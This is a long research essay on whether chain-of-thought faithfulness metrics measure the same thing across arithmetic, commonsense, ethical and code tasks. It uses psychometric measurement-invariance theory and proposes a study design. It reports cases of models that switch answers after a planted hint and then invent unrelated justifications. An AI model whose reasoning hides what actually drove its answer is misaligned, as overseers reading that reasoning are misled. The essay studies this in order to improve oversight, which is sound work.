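# Does a faithfulness metric measure the same thing across tasks and domains?

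## What a faithfulness score is and when two scores are comparable

Large language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. People who oversee a model read this text to find out why the model answered as it did, but it can only tell them that if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which it does, and a faithfulness metric is a procedure for expressing that degree as a number.

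Suppose a metric gives a model's reasoning a score of 0.6 on both an arithmetic word problem and an ethical dilemma. The metric cuts the reasoning short at five points, asks for an answer each time, and calculates the fraction of those answers that differ from the one the model gave after its full reasoning. In both cases, three of the five answers differed. On the word problem, the model guessed at those three points because it had not yet done the multiplication. On the dilemma, it may have favored one side so slightly that almost any change to the text could change its answer. The equal scores show that the reasoning is equally faithful only if the metric relates scores to faithfulness in the same way in both domains, where a domain is a family of tasks such as arithmetic or ethics. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and traits with tests, call this condition measurement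 invariance and have methods for checking it.

### Faithfulness, correctness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the usual definition, under which an explanation is faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes chain-of-thought answering as two draws. The model first draws a chain of thought from the question, then draws an answer from the question and the chain of thought together. The model can still get its answer from the question alone, in which case the answer doesn't depend on the chain of thought.

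Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A model that misremembers a formula, applies it openly and gets a wrong result has given a faithful account of a bad calculation. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a model that changes its answer because the prompt mentions an expert's opinion, then makes up an unrelated justification. That reasoning is unfaithful whether the original answer was right or wrong.

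Plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, is easy to confuse with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the more convincing explanations accompany the right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

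### Four families of metric

Researchers can test whether a model uses its reasoning by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In an example from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the question is what percentage of the whole population has at least four. The model's reasoning led to 7.2%. The researchers then had a second model introduce a mistake, changing the 24% to 20%, and let the reasoning continue from there. It led to 6%, which was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%. This change in the answer is evidence that the model was using the reasoning. The researchers also cut the chain of thought short, reworded it, and replaced it with strings of dots. *CASE* (2026) still uses dots, and defines a score as the share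 of 500 questions on which the answer changes when they replace the reasoning.

A hint test adds a suggestion to the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the suggestion when the model follows it. Young gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. An answer counts as influenced if the model switches to the hinted option. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Across all models and the five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt (the sixth only reorders the options), the rate was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276). It covers only the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer.

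Other scores come from the model's output probabilities or its gradients. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses comprehensiveness, which measures how far the probability of the model's answer falls when the words that an explanation marks as important are deleted. A fall from 0.90 to 0.35 gives a score of 0.55. For chains of thought, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) blocks the answer's access to the reasoning and measures how much the answer probabilities shift. It also uses gradients, which show how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each token (a word or piece of a word). If the sensitivities add up to 6 on the reasoning, 3 on the question and 1 on the answer itself, the reasoning's share of the total is 0.6.

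These scores are less objective than they look. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to a panel of four language models, the first model acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and the second 54.3%. The gradient share ranked them in the same order, but the probability shift ranked them in the opposite order, with high statistical significance. The panel's verdicts are not ground truth either, but because the two scores disagree, at least one of them fails to track faithfulness in the sense of acknowledging the hint.

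Finally, a judge can read the reasoning. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), human experts labelled individual traces as faithful or unfaithful, where a trace is one chain of thought with its question and final answer. For each unfaithful trace, they recorded the kind of failure and, where they could, the steps responsible. Many studies use a language model as the judge instead, and the score then depends heavily on the standard it applies. For example, reasoning such as "a professor favours B, but let me check" mentions the hint without clearly relying on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) put the same hint-test traces through two classifiers. The first matched key phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of models. The second was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. On 2,034 traces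 with the professor hint, the first classifier gave a faithfulness rate of 97.3% and the second gave 53.9%.

Jacovi and Goldberg object to human judges altogether. They argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's process would not need the explanation, so the judge ends up rating plausibility. The objection seems right for a judge who sees only the trace. It is weaker in a hint test, because the experimenter already knows that the hint changed the answer and the judge only has to check whether the trace includes that fact.

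The families overlap, since a hint test needs some kind of judge to complete it. They may also measure different things. Data can contradict the assumption that a single quantity lies behind the scores. Sun trained models to improve on one faithfulness metric at a time, found that the gains did not consistently carry over to the others, and concluded that the metrics capture distinct facets of faithfulness.

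### The score as a sign of something unobserved

Nobody observes faithfulness directly. Teachers are in the same position with mathematical ability, which they infer from answers to test questions. Psychometricians call the unobserved quantity a latent variable and each observed score that they take as a sign of it an indicator. Here faithfulness is the latent variable, and the result of a truncation test or a judge's rating is an indicator. The simplest model of how they relate is a straight line with some noise:

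score = intercept + loading × faithfulness + error

The intercept is the score that an indicator gives when faithfulness is zero. This score need not be zero, because in the truncation test some answers will flip by chance even if they don't depend on the model's reasoning. The loading is how much the score changes when faithfulness rises by one unit, so a metric with a small loading barely separates faithful reasoning from unfaithful. The error covers everything else that affects the score, such as which answer the model happened to sample. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation for items in a personality test. The equation uses a straight line for convenience, but the relation could also be a curve.

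An equation like this always returns numbers, which is a reason for caution. Sühr and colleagues compare using human personality tests on language models to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may show a value but there is no pulse. *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance* (Wu, Li and Zumbo, 2007) distinguishes a latent variable, which is a mathematical object the analyst creates from the scores, from a construct, which is the theoretical thing the analyst hopes it represents. Scores from arithmetic and ethics could share a latent variable other than faithfulness, such as how easily the model changes its answer.

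With these terms in place, the condition from the opening example has an exact form. Meredith gave it in 1993, and Wu and colleagues restate it. Write Y for the score, η (eta) for the latent variable and G for the group, with y, η and g as their particular values. The score is measurement invariant if

F(y | η, g) = F(y | η) for all y, η and g,

where F is the probability of a score of y or lower, given whatever stands to the right of the bar. For faithfulness metrics the groups are domains. In words: once we know how faithful a trace is, learning that it came from an arithmetic problem and not an ethical dilemma tells us nothing more about the score it will get.

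Measurement invariance is a demanding condition because it covers the whole distribution of scores. In the straight-line model, the intercept, the loading and the spread of the errors all have to match. Psychometricians usually work up to it in stages called configural, metric and scalar invariance, or check one indicator at a time for differential item functioning. The condition doesn't require faithfulness itself to have the same distribution, so arithmetic reasoning can be far more faithful on average than ethical reasoning without violating it.

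The project page *Measurement Invariance* raises the same worry about circuits, the parts of a neural network that researchers hold responsible for a particular task. A faithfulness score of 0.85 for a circuit on one task may not mean the same as 0.85 on another. If the prompts for one task vary less, 0.85 may just be easier to reach there. For chains of thought, no published study appears to have run the full sequence of invariance tests on a faithfulness metric across arithmetic, commonsense, ethical and code tasks.

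### True difference or product of the metric

Suppose a kitchen thermometer reads 50 and a cellar thermometer reads 10, and neither has a unit printed on it. If both are in Celsius, the kitchen is dangerously hot. If the kitchen thermometer is in Fahrenheit and the cellar one is in Celsius, the two rooms are equally warm, because 50 °F is 10 °C. We can't tell from the readings alone which is true. Equal readings would not help much either, because the two scales agree only at −40.

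Two domains can have different average faithfulness scores because the reasoning is more faithful in one of them, because the metric's intercept or loading differs between them, or for both reasons.

Researchers who test people have met this problem many times. Wu and colleagues work with mathematics scores from a 1999 international study of school pupils, where a gap between two countries can reflect differences in mathematical skill, but also in the translation of the questions, the curriculum, or how used the pupils are to the answer format. Borsboom (2006), in *When Does Measurement Invariance Matter?*, discusses a screening test for cognitive functioning that asks patients to repeat the phrase "no ifs, ands, or buts". The Spanish version, "no hay peros que valgan", is a fairly literal translation but is easier to say, so Spanish speakers do better on the item than English speakers with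 the same cognitive functioning. Someone who compared only pass rates would conclude that the two groups differ in cognitive functioning.

Results on chains of thought can be read in the same two ways. Lanham and colleagues computed a truncation score for eight tasks, where a higher score means that cutting the reasoning changes the answer more often. The score was 0.44 for algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy grade-school science questions. The model may rely on its reasoning in algebra and ignore it in easy science. Lanham and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation, suggesting that the model uses its reasoning more on tasks it cannot do without it. The accuracies fit, since reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 28% to 43% in algebra, while accuracy on the easy science questions was 96% with or without reasoning.

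But the difference between 0.44 and 0.02 could also come from the metric. On an easy question, a model will give the same answer whether it is given none, half or all of its reasoning, so the score will be near zero even if the text accurately describes how the model reaches its answer. Lanham and colleagues themselves point out that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. We can't tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right.

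We should expect some gaps in scores to reflect true differences between domains, though these are hard to tell from artefacts. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and that the degree may well differ by task, so an explanation method could be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

### A constructed example in two domains

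As an invented example, suppose faithfulness runs from 0 to 1. A metric has an intercept of 0.10 and a loading of 0.80 in arithmetic, but an intercept of 0.30 and a loading of 0.40 in commonsense questions. Ignoring error, the scores are as follows.

| True faithfulness | Arithmetic score | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

In every row, the model is equally faithful in both domains, so any gap between its two scores comes entirely from the metric. The metric scores arithmetic 0.16 higher than commonsense when the model is highly faithful, and 0.16 lower when it is highly unfaithful. At a faithfulness of 0.5, both scores are 0.50, just as the two thermometers agree at minus 40. A researcher who tested only a model at that level might wrongly conclude that the metric is comparable across domains.

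Two tasks can also have the same score but differ in true faithfulness. A score of 0.34 corresponds to a faithfulness of 0.1 in commonsense reasoning and 0.3 in arithmetic, so the arithmetic reasoning is more faithful. At a score of 0.66, the commonsense reasoning is more faithful, with a faithfulness of 0.9 compared with 0.7 for arithmetic.

A researcher who sees only the average scores, say 0.82 in arithmetic and 0.66 in commonsense, can't tell whether faithfulness differs between the domains. Faithfulness could be equal and the lines different, as in the bottom row of the table, or the arithmetic line could hold in both domains, with faithfulness at 0.9 in arithmetic and 0.7 in commonsense. Both explanations reproduce the averages exactly. Each average gives one equation with three unknowns (the intercept, the loading and the mean faithfulness), and scoring more traces with the same metric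 only makes the average more precise. To tell the explanations apart, the researcher needs a different kind of information, such as several indicators for each trace, or traces whose faithfulness is already known. A single score averaged over both domains is ambiguous in the same way.

Some comparisons are still valid. Both lines slope upwards, so the more faithful of two models still gets the higher expected score within arithmetic, and the same is true within commonsense. Borsboom makes this point about human tests. He says it holds if the indicator merely works differently in the two groups, as with the Spanish phrase, but can fail if the indicator also picks up a second trait that varies within each group, as education does among patients who have to name the state they are in. If a truncation score responds to a question's difficulty as well as to faithfulness, rankings within arithmetic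 are in doubt too. A true difference ten times larger than any gap the metric alone could produce would also be safe to report. In the constructed example the metric alone can produce a gap of 0.16, so an observed gap of 0.10 is very weak evidence of a difference in faithfulness.

The opening case involved two single traces, and for these even equal lines are not quite enough. Measurement invariance guarantees that equally faithful traces have the same distribution of scores. Someone looking at two equal scores wants to reason in the other direction, from score to faithfulness. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that the two directions come apart. When the intercepts and loadings are the same in both groups, the best estimate is

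expected faithfulness = (1 − ω) × domain mean + ω × (score − intercept) / loading,

where the domain mean is the average faithfulness in that domain and ω (omega) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from faithfulness and not from error. The noisier the score, the more the estimate leans on what is typical of the domain.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that arithmetic and ethics share an intercept of 0.10 and a loading of 0.80, that ω is 0.75 in both, and that average faithfulness is 0.8 in arithmetic and 0.4 in ethics. A score of 0.6 then gives an estimated faithfulness of about 0.67 for the word problem and 0.57 for the dilemma, because a good score is more likely to be luck in a domain where faithful reasoning is rare. Sočan finds that equal scores imply equal expected faithfulness only if the domains also have the same mean faithfulness and the same ω. A less noisy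 metric narrows the difference between the two estimates, from 0.10 to 0.02 if ω is 0.95 in both domains.

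## Deciding what is compared and collecting scores that can be tested

### Writing down what a score means

An invariance test can only show that a metric measures the same thing in every domain if the researcher has decided what that thing is. Shanklin and colleagues offer a form for writing it down. They split a metric into three choices, which together make up its specification: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the assessments. In symbols,

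score = A[ℓ(c)], with c drawn from ν,

where c is one comparison, ν (nu) describes which comparisons occur and how often, ℓ assesses a comparison, and A combines the results, usually by averaging.

Shanklin and colleagues built this for explanations that weight or select parts of an input, but the truncation test has the same three parts. Its comparisons are the five cuts, its assessment is whether the answer changed, and it combines the results by averaging. A hint test fits less well because a judge has to read the reasoning, whereas Shanklin and colleagues only allow assessments that use the model's output scores. The researcher can still write down what they chose for each of the three parts.

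These choices can reverse a ranking. Let s(x) be the model's score for its answer on input x, such as a probability. Suppose an explanation gives each feature of the input a weight, φ, and let R be the two features with the highest weights. Three existing metrics are then:

- infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²
- sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)
- comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R deleted)

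In the first formula, I is a change to the input, and φ·I is the fall in s that the weights predict. Infidelity is the gap between the predicted and actual falls, so lower is better. Lower sufficiency is also better, because it means R alone nearly supports the answer. Higher comprehensiveness is better.

Shanklin and colleagues use an invented model with four features to prove that the metrics conflict. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present, and removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. Here are three explanations of the same answer.

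| Explanation | Weights | R | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| E2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| E3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

E1 predicts the four single-feature drops perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 are nearly useless without the others, so E1 ranks last on sufficiency. The two metrics rank different explanations first. Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent when, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. This example has no noise, so more data would not remove the disagreement.

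In an invariance test, faithfulness metrics may not all be indicators of one latent variable. Tests that change the reasoning measure whether the answer depends on it, while a hint test measures whether the reasoning mentions the hint that changed the answer. A model's answer could depend on every step it writes even if those steps never mention the hint. It seems safest to treat these as two latent variables until the data show that one is enough.

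Shanklin and colleagues argue that the use of an explanation should settle its specification, as far as anything can. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The notice should show applicants where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing each applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, not with an ideal borrower. By the same reasoning, an overseer who worries about hidden influences should care most about the hint test. Whichever specification is chosen, it has to be the same in every domain, including details such as whether "cut at the halfway point" means half the words or half the steps. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes a preregistration template with a section for planned invariance tests. Completing that section would fix these details before anyone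 sees a score.

### Traces or models as respondents

In a school test, pupils are the respondents, questions are the indicators, and countries might be the groups. There are two sensible ways to assign these roles for faithfulness metrics.

| | Trace layout | Model layout |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | One trace | One model |
| Indicators | Several metrics applied to the trace | The same metrics, averaged over the model's traces in each domain |
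| Domains | Separate groups of traces | Repeated measurements of the same models |
| Sample size | Number of traces | Number of models |

The trace layout suits standard multi-group tests because each trace belongs to only one domain, but pooling traces from several models can be a problem. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that factor analysis, the family of methods that estimates loadings, assumes the same loadings for every respondent in a population. If a researcher pools arithmetic traces from 12 models, the truncation test therefore has to work the same way for all 12. It would be wise to analyse each model separately before pooling.

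In the model layout, the same models appear in every domain, so scores from different domains are not independent. A model that changes its answers easily may get a high truncation score in both arithmetic and ethics for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The analyst therefore has to let the errors of the same indicator correlate across domains. *A life-course and time perspective on the construct validity of psychological distress* does this for a questionnaire that the same people answered in three rounds of a survey.

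In the trace layout, a loading measures how much the score rises from a less faithful trace to a more faithful one. In the model layout, it measures how much a model's average score rises when the model is more faithful overall. A metric could distinguish traces well but models poorly, or the reverse, so someone who reads single traces to catch bad decisions needs the trace layout, and someone who ranks models needs the model layout.

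The nearest published example of the model layout measures accuracy rather than faithfulness. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) scored 102 models on 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, which take the place of domains. For each language, they estimated every problem's difficulty and discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply a problem separates strong models from weak ones, and it corresponds to a loading. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between languages was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. If faithfulness metrics behave the same way, equal loadings will be harder to find than their early place in the sequence of invariance tests suggests.

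Dhar and colleagues could compare the same problem in English and Swahili because one version is a translation of the other. A study of faithfulness across domains cannot match problems this way, since an ethical dilemma cannot be translated into a multiplication problem, so it can keep only the probe the same.

### What to record about each trace

The researcher should start with at least four indicators of the same latent variable. In one domain, the straight-line model has an intercept, a loading and an error variance for each indicator, so k indicators give 3k unknowns once the analyst has fixed the scale of the latent variable. The analyst can calculate k means, k variances and k(k − 1)/2 covariances from the data. With three indicators, there are nine statistics for nine unknowns, so the model's fit can't be tested. With four, there are 14 statistics for 12 unknowns, so the fit can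 be tested, and the model may well fail. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that no model of human personality fitted language models' answers acceptably, which ruled out a multi-group comparison.

The indicators should also make different mistakes. Across all of Young's influenced answers, phrase matching alone gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4%, adding the panel of models raised it to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. The first two scores both depend on phrase matching. If it misclassifies a trace, both may be wrong, and the shared error could look like shared faithfulness in a factor analysis.

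Repeating a probe makes it less noisy. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score when answers are either right or wrong and question difficulty is evenly spread. For faithfulness, the researcher should keep the chain of thought fixed and redraw only the answer that follows it, because a new chain may be more or less faithful than the old one.

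Next, a study needs to use the same probes and the same mix of hints in every domain. The panel method and Sonnet, which disagreed widely about Young's professor hint, were only 2.9 percentage points apart on hints that give the answer away through grading code. Suppose a study used only grading hints in arithmetic and only professor hints in ethics. At the published rates, the panel method would score ethics 16.7 points higher than arithmetic (97.3% against 80.6%), while Sonnet would score it 23.8 points lower (53.9% against 77.7%). The hints and the judges would produce both gaps even if the domains were identical.

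The researcher should then record anything else that might affect the score: whether the answer was correct, the difficulty of the question, the length of the chain and the number of answer options. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports, for example, that 69% of the traces that FaithCoT-Bench annotators marked unfaithful had wrong answers, and that one signal of unfaithfulness was largely a count of reasoning steps. Difficulty is best estimated from other models' accuracy on the question, so that it doesn't simply repeat whether the tested model got it right. An ethical dilemma may have no agreed answer, in which case correctness should be left blank.

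Refusals should stay blank too. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, collected 37 models' answers to a difficult exam and kept 29 of the models, because content filters, failed requests and other problems had left gaps in the rest. For several of the excluded models, the gaps clustered in particular subjects. Sharma et al. warn that counting missing answers as wrong could create false differences between subjects. Faithfulness scores could be distorted in the same way if models refuse ethical questions more often than arithmetic ones.

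Finally, the researcher needs candidate anchors, which are indicators expected to behave alike in every domain, so that they can be used to put the domains on one scale. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) chose four in advance because they were expected to work alike for Black and White respondents. Dhar and colleagues chose theirs from the data, taking the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. This requires less theory but is somewhat circular, because the questions that look most stable in a sample may look that way partly by luck. For hint tests, the grading hint is a reasonable candidate because the judges nearly agreed on it, but it would still need testing, since their agreement doesn't show that it works alike across domains.

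### Traces that share a question or a model

Two traces on the same question tend to have similar scores, and so do two traces from the same model. Treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Miller compared ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models' scores with ones that account for groups of related questions. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on a mathematics test with each problem in ten languages.

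*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for the loss:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the average number of observations in a cluster, such as the traces that share a question, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. Dividing the number of traces by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. The formula concerns averages, so it is only a guide to how precisely a study can estimate loadings. For Miller's mathematics test, the design effect is 1.88², or about 3.5. With ten versions of each problem, ρ works out at about 0.28.

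A cluster bootstrap is the simplest remedy. The analyst draws questions at random with replacement, keeping all the traces of each question together, and repeats the analysis on perhaps 2,000 such samples to see how much the result varies. This works poorly with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a threshold of about 50 and warns that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. FaithCoT-Bench has hundreds of questions but only four models. When Angdembay and colleagues resampled its questions, the interval for one result hardly changed, but when they resampled eight combinations of model and domain, the interval for another result nearly doubled in width.

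A multilevel model handles the problem directly by adding a term for each question and another for each model. Leaving one out can make a test miss a difference between groups. Im, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of Not Addressing Partially Cross-Classified Multilevel Structure in Testing Measurement Invariance*, simulated students who belong to both a school and a neighbourhood. They gave one group of schools a loading of 0.90 and the other a loading of 0.75, 0.65 or 0.55. An invariance test that ignored neighbourhoods had very little power to detect the difference. A second approach, which included both schools and neighbourhoods and used group membership to predict the indicators, performed acceptably at detecting unequal intercepts. In a faithfulness study, questions correspond to schools because each belongs to one domain, and models correspond to neighbourhoods because they cut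 across domains.

Ignoring clusters can also produce false positives. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* found false-positive rates of roughly 20% to 50% when an effect varied between clusters but the analysis treated it as constant. If the gap in scores between arithmetic and ethics differs from model to model, it is an effect that varies between clusters, with each model as a cluster.

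Whether to treat models as clusters depends on the claim. If a researcher only wants to know how a metric works for 12 named models, it is enough to give each model its own parameters and cluster by question. If the claim is about language models in general, those 12 are a small sample of the models it covers, so the analysis also needs to treat models as clusters.

### How many traces and how many models

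Published advice on sample size for the trace layout varies. *The Rules of Thumb for Sample Size Needed for SEM* gives 100 cases per group. *Measurement invariance of the inventory of Callous‑Unemotional traits in different age groups* uses a minimum of 200 and accepts groups as unequal as 200 and 800. *Scale length does matter*, a simulation study of invariance tests, treats 250 per group as relatively small and 1,000 as large.

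The spread is reasonable because no single rule suits every model. Wolf and colleagues (2013) simulated models with latent variables and found that the required sample ranged from 30 to 460 cases. *Power and Precision in Confirmatory Factor Analytic Tests of Measurement Invariance* (2007) shows that power also depends on the number of indicators per latent variable and on how much of their variation it explains. Faithfulness probes are likely to be noisy, which is a reason to collect more than the minimum. Collecting 300 traces per domain from one model, each on a different question, avoids clustering by question and keeps each group above 250.

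Pooling 12 such models gives 3,600 traces per domain, with 12 traces on each question. If ρ is 0.28, as in Miller's mathematics test, the design effect is about 4.1 and the effective sample is about 880 traces. For a claim about models in general, each model is a cluster of 300 traces. A ρ of 0.05 would then give a design effect of about 16 and an effective sample of about 226. Adding questions would barely increase the effective sample, which cannot exceed 12 ÷ 0.05, or 240.

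The model layout needs many more models than most faithfulness studies include. Four indicators in four domains make 16 variables. The rules of thumb of 5 to 10 cases per variable would require 80 to 160 models, a range that includes the 102 models of Dhar and colleagues. With 12 models, the standard analysis can't be run, because a covariance matrix of 16 variables computed from 12 rows can't be inverted. The least restricted version of the statistical model would also have 78 unknowns: 16 each of loadings, intercepts and error variances, 6 correlations between the domains' latent variables, and 24 correlations between the errors of repeated indicators.

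Sharma and colleagues had this problem with 29 models and 428 questions, and had to abandon confirmatory factor analysis, the usual tool for invariance tests. They used simpler statistics instead and simulated exams to check what they could detect with 29 models. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the main variation in the real answers. In simulated exams that measured only one ability, the labels still explained 3.1% on average, and anything below 4.2% was compatible with chance. The simulations also showed that 29 models were enough to detect clearly distinct abilities, but not small differences.

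Before collecting data, researchers studying faithfulness should run a simulation like this that deliberately includes unequal loadings or intercepts. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* is a useful template for the model layout because it simulates three indicators measured on three occasions in groups of 25 to 200 people.

### A data table for four domains

The following design is constructed to match these numbers. It uses 300 questions in each domain and 12 models, all with public weights because one indicator needs their gradients. Every model answers every question once without a hint and once with one. There are five kinds of hint, each used on 60 questions per domain, and all the models get the same hint on the same question. Each row of the table holds the trace from one run without a hint and the outcome of the matching run with a hint.

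| Columns | Contents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Trace, question, source dataset, model, domain | 5 |
| Indicators | Answers changed out of five by truncation, by an inserted mistake and by replacement with dots; the reasoning's share of the gradients | 4 |
| Hinted run | Kind of hint; whether the answer switched; whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to each of two judges | 4 |
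| Other influences | Correct with reasoning; correct without reasoning; difficulty; chain length; number of answer options | 5 |

For code, the researcher also has to define what counts as a changed answer. Two programs can differ in every line and do the same thing, so it makes sense to treat the answer as changed only if the new program passes a different set of the same tests.

The counts are the same in each domain. The number of influenced answers is an estimate based on Young's study, in which the model switched to the hinted option in about 34% of hinted runs (10,276 of 29,880, if every planned run produced an answer).

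| | Arithmetic | Commonsense | Ethical | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Rows per model | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Rows, all 12 models | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
| Indicator scores | 14,400 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 14,400 | 57,600 |
| Influenced answers, expected | 1,240 | 1,240 | 1,240 | 1,240 | 4,950 |
| Influenced answers per kind of hint, expected | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 990 |

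The three probes that change the reasoning need five extra answers each, or 15 per row and 216,000 in all. The hint columns have less data than the rest, because only about 100 influenced answers remain for each model in each domain, and fewer where the hints are less persuasive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard confidence intervals for samples this small and favours a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. Pooling the models gives about 250 answers for each kind of hint in each domain, which is enough to test each kind separately if the clustering by question and model is mild.

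Averaging the same table within each model and domain gives the model layout, but with only 12 rows. With the same total of 14,400 traces, a researcher could instead test 100 models on 36 questions per domain. That would be enough models by the looser rule of thumb, but each average would be based on only 36 traces.

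## How arithmetic, commonsense, ethical and code tasks can shift a score

The average scores in a table like this would differ across the four domains even if all the traces were equally faithful, and many of the reasons are predictable. Some change a metric's intercept, some change its loading, and some change both.

Some of the gaps are artefacts only if faithfulness means that the reasoning truthfully describes how the model got its answer. Under that meaning, a model that could answer without the reasoning can get a misleadingly low score. If faithfulness means that the answer depends on the reasoning, that model really is less faithful.

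### Arithmetic

Researchers usually test arithmetic reasoning by deleting a step, or putting a mistake into one, and checking whether the answer changes. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, includes one about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A model might write two steps: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, then 9 × 2 = $18. If a researcher deletes the first step, the second still contains the 9, and if they delete the second, the model only has to double 9. The answer is $18 in both cases, so the step-removal score is zero, even if the model used both steps to get its answer.

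In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of GSM8K problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first, so it plainly depended on its reasoning. Yet removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty take this to mean that the structure of the reasoning helps and the content doesn't. But a model that can't solve a whole problem directly may still be able to fill in one missing step, or copy the answer from the last line.

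Other models scored very differently on GSM8K, with necessity at 87.5% for o4-mini and 92.5% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. What this metric measures may therefore depend on whether a model repairs an incomplete text or accepts it as written, as well as on the domain.

Tests that insert mistakes have a similar problem, because arithmetic mistakes are easy to spot. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) gave 12 open models flawed reasoning to continue from, in seven tasks that include mathematics and code. They count an output as faithful only if its reasoning and answer agree both with and without the flawed text, and the flawed text changes either the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. Under this rule, a model that points out the flaw and returns to its original answer is unfaithful, because neither changed. Han and colleagues found 49.7% of outputs unfaithful, with failures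 concentrated in mathematics and code. Most failures came from outputs that contradicted themselves, so corrected flaws can't be the main reason, but they could account for some of the difference between tasks.

Repairing the text lowers the scores of traces whose answers depended on it, but scores already near zero stay there. We should therefore expect these metrics to have a smaller loading where repairs are easy, with little change in the intercept.

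### Commonsense

The steps in commonsense reasoning often don't follow from one another. Asked where to keep milk, a model might write that milk spoils in the warmth and that refrigerators are cold. Deleting both sentences wouldn't remove either fact from the model. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, suggest that capable models may hold the content of their reasoning in their parameters and use it without writing it down. The text could then describe the process accurately but have no measurable effect on the answer, so any metric that edits the text would have a small loading.

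Bentham and colleagues propose finding the parameters that hold a reasoning step, changing them, and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers have since built metrics based on making a model unlearn its reasoning steps, but Sun reports that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the scores substantially.

Direct comparisons between commonsense and arithmetic are scarce, and the direction of the difference varies by model. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 6.3% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 4.8% of the time on GSM8K, an arithmetic dataset. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 3.8% and 3.6%. Only Nemotron-Ultra showed a clear drop, from 88.7% on arithmetic to 69.3% on commonsense.

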